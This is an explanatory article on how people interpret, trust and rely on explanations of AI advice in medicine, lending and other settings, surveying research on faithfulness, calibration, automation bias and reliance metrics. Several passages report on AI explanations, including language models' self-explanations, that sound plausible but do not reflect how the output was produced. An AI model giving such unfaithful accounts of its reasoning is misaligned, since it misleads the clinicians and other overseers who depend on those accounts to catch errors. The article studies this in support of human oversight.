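# How people interpret and trust explanations of AI advice

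## What is an explanation of AI advice, and what is it meant to do?

An explanation of AI advice is anything given with an AI system's recommendation to convey why the system made it or how the system works. It may be a coloured patch on a scan, a list of the factors behind a credit decision or a paragraph of prose. Such explanations come with AI decision support, software that recommends an answer or action while a person makes the final decision. Hospitals use this software in diagnosis, and banks use it in lending.

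A hospital doctor might have a patient whose respiratory failure could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), each of which needs different treatment. The doctor has the patient's history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. An AI system has also processed the X-ray and gives a high rating for pneumonia. It shows a heatmap over the image, a layer of colour that is brightest where the pixels most influenced the rating. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour and colleagues put clinicians in roughly this position.

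The doctor has a reason to accept the rating if the heatmap colours a cloudy patch of lung, and a reason to doubt it if the colour is over the collarbone or the spine, where pneumonia does not show.

### The main kinds of explanation

A heatmap is one of several kinds of explanation. The table lists the main ones, each with an example from the X-ray case or a loan application.

| Kind | What produces it | Example |
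|---|---|---|
| Influential factors | A method scores how far each input pushed the output up or down | "Fever +25 points, white-cell count +20, normal oxygen level −5" |
| Highlighted regions | A method scores each part of an image or text and colours the parts with the highest scores | A heatmap over the lower left lung |
| Similar past cases | A search retrieves stored cases that lie close to this one | Three earlier X-rays from patients with confirmed pneumonia |
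| Counterfactual | A search finds a small change to the inputs that would reverse the output | "Had your income been €4,000 higher, the system would have recommended the loan" |
| Confidence score | The system puts a probability on its own output | "Pneumonia: 82%" |
| Rationale | A language model writes reasons in ordinary language | "The cloudy area in the left lung, together with the fever, suggests pneumonia" |
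| Reasoning trace | A language model writes out steps before it gives its answer | "The heart is of normal size, so heart failure is less likely. Next, the lungs..." |

Lists of influential factors often show how much each input raised or lowered the system's output. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these amounts by dividing the difference between the system's average output and its present output among the inputs. If the average patient gets a 20% rating for pneumonia and this patient gets 60%, the scores must add up to 40 points, as they do in the first row of the table (25 + 20 − 5). The doctor can see from the list how much the fever counted, but has to use medical judgment to decide whether it should have counted that much.

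The simplest way to make a heatmap is to cover one patch of the image at a time, run the system again each time, and colour the patches that changed the output most when covered. The heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Infection and fluid from a failing heart can cloud the same part of a lung, so the same heatmap may fit either diagnosis.

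Counterfactual explanations are incomplete in a different way, because many small changes could reverse the same output (for example, €4,000 more income or €6,000 less debt) and somebody has to choose which one the applicant sees.

Confidence scores fit the definition of an explanation least well because they contain no reasons. Researchers often test them alongside the other kinds because they serve the same purpose, and they come closest to what the doctor wants to know, how likely this advice is to be wrong. They are useful for this only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 82% of all outputs with a score of 82% are right.

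### Local or global, faithful or plausible

Every example in the table is a local explanation, meaning it explains one particular output. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. For the X-ray system, it might be a document on which hospitals supplied the training images, which features count most across all patients, and how often the system errs on patients over 80. A doctor could learn from it to be careful with the system's advice on elderly patients, but couldn't use it to determine whether the system is wrong about a particular 84-year-old.

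In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The account should include enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients. The agency also recommends information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values.

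Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguished two properties of explanations that other researchers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Their example is a system with a second component that writes explanations. Developers train this component on reasons people have written, so it learns to write similar ones. For a chest X-ray, it will write what a radiologist might, about cloudy areas in the lung. But nothing in the training ties that text to the calculation behind the diagnosis. The text could still be about the lung even if the diagnosis rested on low bone density, a sign of old age.

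The worst explanation for the doctor is one that is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful heatmap that highlights the spine looks odd, which helps the doctor see that the advice has a bad basis. An unfaithful explanation that looks odd may lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis, but at least the doctor will go back to the evidence. An unfaithful explanation that looks sensible removes the reason to check. Jacovi and Goldberg, thinking of legal decisions, also thought this might be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about language models, which write fluent reasons for their own answers. It argues that research on these models had put too much weight on plausibility, and that most evaluations of their self-explanations tested little else.

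People explain things for more than one purpose. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists five purposes, drawn from research on human explanation. A person may want to learn something for future decisions, check whether the explainer has understood the matter, correct the explainer, assign blame, or justify a conclusion and persuade others of it. The doctor with the heatmap is mainly checking. A company that sells the software may care more about persuasion, and a persuasive explanation convinces people whether or not the diagnosis is right. The paper therefore treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

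### Trust and reliance

People had trouble with automated advice long before current AI. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed much of the vocabulary for this trouble by studying autopilots, alarms and industrial controls. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways of dealing with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads the operator to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without proper regard for human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

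Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, and many false alarms on designers who ignore the base rate (how often the fault occurs). Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects every fault but also sounds on 1% of the flights without one. Over 1,000 flights, pilots will hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false. They therefore have good reason to ignore the alarm, even though it is right on 99% of flights.

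*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) described misuse as relying too heavily on an automated aid and disuse as using it too little. Research on AI advice has kept this distinction but applies it to individual decisions. Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

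Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust is a large part of why people rely on automation too much or too little. In one of their cases, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits.

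Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, other factors, such as workload and self-confidence, also affect reliance. A doctor may trust the X-ray system but not open it because it takes too long to load. Another may distrust it but follow it anyway at the end of a night shift because there is no time to look for anything better. A person's stated trust is therefore a poor measure of what they do.

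Lee and See wanted trust to match what the automation can do, which they called calibration. For them, more trust is not an improvement in itself. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They added two finer measures. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's performance barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular parts of the system. If X-ray software is good at pneumonia but not at heart failure, a doctor who trusts it equally on both has trust of low specificity.

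Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. According to the FDA, it can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because no prompt appeared (an error of omission). The agency expects the bias to grow in urgent situations, where clinicians have too little time to consider other information.

Complacency, a related idea, is poor monitoring of a system that seems dependable. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, and linked complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. A doctor who follows a system's wrong diagnosis because nothing on the screen or in the patient's history contradicts it has over-relied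 on the system, as researchers use the term, but has not shown automation bias.

### The hope that explanations carry

Suppose the X-ray system is right on 80 patients in 100. A doctor who knows this can have calibrated trust in the system and still not know which 20 patients it got wrong. Explanations are offered in the hope that a person who sees the reasons for a recommendation can tell good advice from bad.

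The hope that explanations will help people catch an AI system's mistakes is most reasonable when the system has learned a shortcut. Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the Michigan experiment, gives the example of training data where doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on that data may learn to associate being female with low risk. A low rating for a female patient looks like any other low rating unless it comes with a list of influential factors. If "female" is near the top of that list, the doctor has a chance to object.

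Accepting more advice is easy to confuse with getting better at telling good advice from bad, because both can lead to more good decisions. Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor follows 70% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. The doctor then follows 56 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones. If an explanation merely makes every recommendation more convincing, so that the doctor follows 90%, those numbers rise to 72 and 18. Good decisions, counted as right advice followed and wrong advice rejected, increase from 62 to 74 because the system is usually right. But over-reliance increases too, and the doctor is no better at spotting errors. Advocates of explanations hope they will help the doctor follow more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

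A doctor can use an explanation to catch an AI's mistake only if several conditions hold. The explanation has to be faithful to how the system reached its advice, or the doctor is inspecting the wrong thing. The error also has to be visible in the explanation, and a heatmap may not reveal it if the system used the right part of the lung but misread it. The doctor needs enough medical knowledge to recognise a bad reason and enough understanding of heatmaps to know what the colours mean. Jabbour describes the difficulty as one of understanding both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". Even a visible flaw may not be enough, since clinicians in the University of Michigan experiment still made errors when heatmaps clearly marked irrelevant features such as bone density.

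Regulators also hope that explanations will help people judge AI advice for themselves. US law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device rules, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely primarily on their own judgement. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 explains how makers can meet this condition, though software that analyses X-rays remains a regulated device regardless. The European Commission's current text of Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, human overseers must be able to override the system and stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

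Most of the European rules have not yet taken effect. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need to comply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, start to apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) includes recruitment and credit scoring among these uses and places medical devices in a second group, for which the date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III. The rules that classify those systems start to apply in December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so the right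 probably has little practical effect until then.

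## How do researchers measure trust and over-reliance?

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do with the advice. The two measures often give different results, and some common measures of behaviour can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

### Trust questionnaires

The most popular questionnaire, from *Foundations for an empirically determined scale of trust in automated systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000), predates current AI. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Most of the others express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Researchers typically reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all twelve. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust, so a doctor who is confident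 in an X-ray system's pneumonia diagnoses but wary of its heart failure diagnoses may get the same middling score as a doctor with no opinion.

The questionnaire also skews answers towards positive ratings, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019). A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two groups who fill in the same questionnaire is safer, because the skew should affect both.

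Hoffman and colleagues proposed a newer scale for explainable AI. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, used seven of its items, including "The outputs of the [system X] are very predictable" and "I like using the [system X] for decision making". They dropped the only negative item, "I am wary of the AI", because an earlier validation had found that the scale was more consistent without it.

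A high score on this scale can reflect too much trust rather than calibrated trust. One item includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which nobody should fully agree with about a fallible system. To measure calibration, researchers have to vary the quality of the AI and check whether people's ratings change with it. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) had people rate two systems for recognising handwritten numbers. One was 99% accurate in a first test but 80% accurate in a second, a sign that it might have memorised its examples. The other was 95% and 90% accurate, so people with calibrated trust should rate it higher.

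Newen and colleagues also used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which people rate statements such as "This explanation of how the machine learner works is satisfying". The scale measures opinions of the explanation rather than of the AI. An unfaithful explanation can score highly if it reads well.

Questionnaires only weakly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice (0.425 squared). It correlated even less with their use of the explanations (0.26).

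Gao and colleagues found a similar gap among 34 people with programming experience, who decided whether to accept changes to software. A language model recommended accepting or rejecting each change, and each participant used three versions of the system.

| What people saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched the AI | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
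| Recommendation and review comments | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| The same, plus detailed explanations within the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

People reported the most trust in the version with detailed explanations, but they followed the version with only review comments most often. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail gave people more to object to. The evidence is thin, because the differences between the two versions with explanations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every recommendation matched the software project's actual decision, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

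### Agreement, switching, weight of advice and time

The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. But people might have reached the same answer without the AI. A doctor who spots pneumonia before seeing the system recommend the same diagnosis will agree with it, even if the recommendation had no effect on the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore argues that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice.

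Researchers can instead count switches, cases where someone first disagreed with the AI and then adopted its answer. A switch is better evidence of influence, but the count includes switches from a right answer to a wrong one as well as the reverse.

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. Suppose a doctor first puts the probability of pneumonia at 40%, sees that an AI puts it at 80%, and settles on 60%. The doctor has moved 20 of the 40 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor had adopted it.

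Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), give the formula for the weight of advice as the absolute difference between the final and first answers, divided by the absolute difference between the advice and the first answer. Because this formula ignores direction, a doctor who starts at 40% and is advised 80% scores 0.5 whether they rise to 60% or drop to 20%, so researchers need to keep track of the direction separately. Campagner and colleagues add that the measure does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, and that it is informative only for numerical answers.

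Time spent on a decision is a rough measure of how much people check the advice. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, decisions took from 11 seconds to more than 19 minutes, with no significant difference between the versions. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because a longer explanation takes longer to read. Very short times are more informative. Some people in a pilot study finished so quickly that the researchers suspected shallow reviews and made everyone in the main study write down a reason for each decision.

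### Answering before and after the advice

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. In the standard design, which comes from older research on human advisers, participants answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this kind of design.

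Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people may stick to their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody decides independently before the AI is involved. A doctor who opens a scan with the AI's heatmap already on it may behave differently from one who must first commit to a diagnosis. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore concentrate on designs that show the case and the advice together, though these do not reveal what the person would have decided alone.

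*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the two-answer design to define two ratios that many later experiments have adopted. The ratios exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice. When there are only two possible answers, either the person or the AI is right in each remaining case, but not both.

Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would have perfect judgement about when to switch.

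Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on eight and wrong on eight. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30% without the highlights and 39% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 72% without them and 69% with them, not a significant difference. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40, so a researcher who measured only trust would have seen no effect.

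Each ratio uses only part of the data, which makes it less precise. Each participant in this experiment received eight wrong recommendations and initially answered correctly in roughly half of all cases, so the relative self-reliance ratio used about four decisions per person.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 100 patients have pneumonia. The doctor answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and answers again, never changing an answer that matches the AI's. The invented figures below show how many of the doctor's final answers are right without and with explanations of the advice.

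| First answer and advice | Patients | Right at the end, without explanations | Right at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Only the doctor right | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither right | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Explanations raise relative AI reliance from 24/30 (0.80) to 27/30 (0.90) and lower relative self-reliance from 6/15 (0.40) to 3/15 (0.20). They prevent three errors of under-reliance but cause three of over-reliance, so accuracy stays at 70%.

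A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect, while one who reported only relative AI reliance would conclude that they worked. Agreement with the AI also rises from 88% to 94%, which might look like a gain in trust. The hospital would want to know about both kinds of error, because the three new mistakes may be worse for patients than the three that the explanations prevented, for example if the new ones are missed infections and the prevented ones were unnecessary antibiotics.

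*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment that found something close to this trade-off. Relative AI reliance was higher among people who saw explanations with examples than among those who saw only which features had influenced the AI. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The size of both effects is uncertain. The fall in relative self-reliance, for instance, could have been from 1% to about 25%.

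It is just as misleading to report reliance without decision quality. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is right on seven of ten decisions. Someone who always follows it gets seven right, and someone who always overrides it gets three right. Someone who follows it seven times gets all ten right if those are the seven correct recommendations, but only four right if they include all three wrong ones. Either result is compatible with a report that people followed 70% of the advice.

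Human–AI synergy means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the invented example, the doctor alone is right on 55% of patients and the AI alone on 70%, so synergy would require more than 70%. Neither version of the example reaches that, although a doctor who always knew when to switch to the AI's answer would get 85%. In many experiments, people working with an AI have also done worse than the AI alone.

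Schemmer and colleagues use the same standard but call it "complementary team performance". Schoeffer and colleagues define "complementarity" more loosely, as doing better than the AI alone. If the doctor alone were right on 80 patients, the AI alone on 70 and the pair on 75, this would be complementarity in their sense but not synergy, because the doctor would do better without the AI.

### What signal detection adds

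Both ratios mix a person's general willingness to switch with their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signal from noise, can separate the two. Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have applied it to the detection of AI errors.

Signal detection theory can be applied to switching by counting a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 1 minus relative self-reliance. Sensitivity (d′) is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the person switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The criterion is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a lower value means the person switches more readily.

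In the invented example, the hit rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.60 to 0.80. Sensitivity falls from 0.59 to 0.44, and the criterion falls from −0.55 to −1.06. The doctor has become much more willing to switch and, if anything, slightly worse at judging when to do so. With so few cases, the small fall in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the improvement that advocates of explanations hope for.

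By the same arithmetic, people in the hotel-review experiment who saw no highlights switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took this group's 72% relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the group was reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. A rough calculation from the group averages puts d′ at 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, so the highlights may have helped people slightly to tell right advice from wrong.

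*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separation matters. Written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%). The paper cautions against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two problems differently. They calculate how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree, then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. Part of the gap comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss. The rest, discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

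Guo and colleagues applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this worsened their results only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so an explanation that only made people more sceptical would have improved results very little.

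Discrimination loss can also mislead, because it can fall even when people get worse at telling whether they or the AI is right. Suppose an ideal doctor in the invented example could always tell who was right, and so could reach 85%. Without explanations, the real doctor falls 15 percentage points short, losing 3 by switching too often and 12 by switching in the wrong cases. With explanations, the doctor loses 9 by switching too often and 6 by switching in the wrong cases. Discrimination loss has halved although d′ has fallen, because a doctor who switches nearly every time has fewer choices left to get wrong, and one who always followed the AI would have no discrimination loss.

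### Competing definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what appropriate reliance means. Raees and Papangelis found three definitions among the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, in which it is appropriate to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever the person first thought. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which focuses on whether the technology's influence on a person's decisions does good or harm.

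The choice of definition can change the result considerably. In the invented example without explanations, the AI is wrong about 30 patients, and the doctor ends up with the same wrong answer for 24 of them. On the traditional view, over-reliance is 80%. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude the 15 patients the doctor had already misjudged alone and count 9 switches among the remaining 15, or 60%. Under the dominance view, someone who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", a contradiction in terms on the other two views.

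Sixteen of the 22 studies in the review reported the accuracy of final decisions, the most common behavioural measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight under-reliance. Twenty also included subjective measures such as trust or confidence, though Raees and Papangelis argue that these do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

A single measure can have more than one formula. In a table of earlier measures, Campagner and colleagues define the "switch fraction" as the number of switches divided by the number of initial disagreements. In their own framework, they divide the switches by the number of recommendations given, and they say the literature also calls this the switch fraction. For the doctor without explanations, the first formula gives 73% and the second 33%. Schemmer and colleagues defined "appropriateness of reliance" as the pair of ratios, but Campagner and colleagues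 describe it as a score that can only be 0 or 1.

Campagner and colleagues propose measuring influence instead of agreement. Their influence index is the agreement between people's final decisions and the AI minus the agreement between their first decisions and the AI, with both corrected for chance. They applied it to four medical studies with 330 clinicians. Final decisions matched the AI about equally often in a study of knee scans (71%) and a study of spinal X-rays (72%), but the influence index was about 0 for the knee scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The knee specialists' overall agreement with the AI had therefore barely changed after they saw its advice. The X-ray figure is rough because that study had only seven orthopaedists and twelve images.

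Most of these measures depend on a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that there is often no such answer for the output of generative AI, and that researchers have hardly begun to work out how to measure appropriate reliance on it.

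## What do people take from an explanation when they read it?

People can read an explanation as evidence and check whether its reasons are good. For example, a doctor might reject a diagnosis after seeing that the heatmap highlights the collarbone. People can also read an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, even if they can't follow it. A doctor might feel more confident simply because the software produces heatmaps.

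Researchers can remove or corrupt an explanation's content to test whether people check its reasons or respond only to its presence. If people check the reasons, an empty explanation should not raise their trust, and a nonsensical one should lower it. Otherwise, anything that looks like an explanation should raise trust about as much as a real one.

### Explanations with nothing in them

The method comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small (copying five pages), 60% agreed without hearing a reason and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Researchers call such an empty reason placebic.

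Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether the effect carries over to software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, for instance that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw what the researchers called real explanations, which mentioned calories, body-mass index and nutritional values and gave a figure for the system's certainty.

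| Explanations | Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (out of 5) | Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 4 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 5 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations felt they understood how the app worked, although it had told them nothing about this. With ten people per group, all with a background in IT, Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests and treated the results as a reason to run larger experiments.

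The salad result is also ambiguous. The placebic text included a promise that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed the promise rather than been persuaded by the empty reason attached to it. The real explanations gave people very little they could check, so the similar scores don't prove that people ignore content when an explanation has some.

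A larger experiment used explanations that differed much more clearly in content. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people learn the best age for various imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each. A third saw no explanations. Another third saw placebic ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest saw informative ones, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten more scenarios without explanations.

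People learned from the informative explanations. Their test answers were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years in the placebic group and 2.87 in the group without explanations. The advantage over having no explanation was statistically significant for the bonus payments people earned, but not for the error. Yet people were just as satisfied with the AI agent when its explanations were placebic, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer the informative ones.

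The experiment only partly supports the idea that any explanation will please people. Shymanski and colleagues had expected the placebic group to be more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations, but it wasn't. Participants also saw the correct answers during practice, so they never had to decide whether to trust the AI.

The earlier experiments on placebic (empty) explanations that Shymanski and colleagues summarise had conflicting results. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI system. Liu found that they raised trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that they made human, but not AI, content moderators seem less biased. People may be more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to other people than to software.

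Even explanations with real content do not reliably raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), every format of explanation raised trust in a system for optimisation tasks. But in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people who saw full explanations of a system's actions trusted it less than people who saw none, possibly because the explanations were too long or complex. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see an explanation merely as a sign of competence.

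### Explanations with the wrong content

Doctors who treat diabetes have to adjust insulin doses from day to day. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI system that recommends a dose and shows how much each of up to ten factors, such as recent blood-glucose readings, raised or lowered it. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and the explanation, with at least a week between steps. The researchers compared each choice with the dose a panel of three specialists had recommended.

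Clinicians working alone had an average error of 1.14 units of insulin. The error fell to 1.01 units when they saw the AI's dose and to 0.89 when they also saw the explanation, though the last improvement was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the real explanations with faulty ones without the clinicians' knowledge. They shuffled the factors and the amounts, so that a factor might appear with another factor's effect, and experts confirmed that no item was medically plausible. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all among the junior doctors.

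The content of the explanations therefore seems to have mattered to the clinicians, but it is less clear how. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines changes in accuracy and confidence. The score falls if a doctor believes a nonsensical explanation and changes a good dose to a bad one, but it also falls if a doctor reads carefully, notices the nonsense and keeps the good dose while feeling less sure of it. He and colleagues conclude that poor explanations can do harm, which would fit the first case better than the second. The experiment had only ten cases and eight clinicians, and everyone followed the steps in the same order, so it cannot settle the question.

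An older experiment suggests that people notice bad explanations mainly when they also have other reasons for doubt. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared systems that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, each with no explanations, faithful ones or random ones. Explanations never raised reported trust, and they lowered it for the best system. People distrusted the worst system whatever explanation it gave. At 76% accuracy, the content of the explanations affected people's behaviour. They relied on the system most when its explanations were faithful and resisted it most when the explanations were random, perhaps because they could also see the system making mistakes.

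Plausible but unfaithful explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw AI predictions with explanations of this kind, which the researchers called "bogus". Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group without explanations. Most people relied on their own intuition, which is easy to do on a subject like pop songs.

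People seem to read an explanation for evidence when it contains something they can use. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants judged which of two answers from a language model was more trustworthy. They chose the more reliable answer in 84 of 300 cases without explanations, and in 165 of 300 when they also saw explanations of the answers' grounding, sources or coverage. Explanations of grounding changed the most choices, often on factual questions. Explanations of coverage had less effect, perhaps because people could see from an answer itself how much it covered.

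### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overestimate how well they understand a process or device, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to describe it. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with explanations of AI. According to the summary by Shymanski and colleagues, people who saw local explanations thought they understood the system better than they did, especially if they were not experts in the subject. They rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on how the system worked.

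Local explanations could have this effect. Suppose fever raises an X-ray system's pneumonia rating by 25 points in patients with a high white-cell count, but by only 5 points in everyone else. A doctor who has seen explanations for three patients, all with high counts, may conclude that fever always adds 25 points. Each explanation was correct, but the doctor has learned the wrong rule and won't discover the mistake until asked to predict the system's rating for a patient with a normal count.

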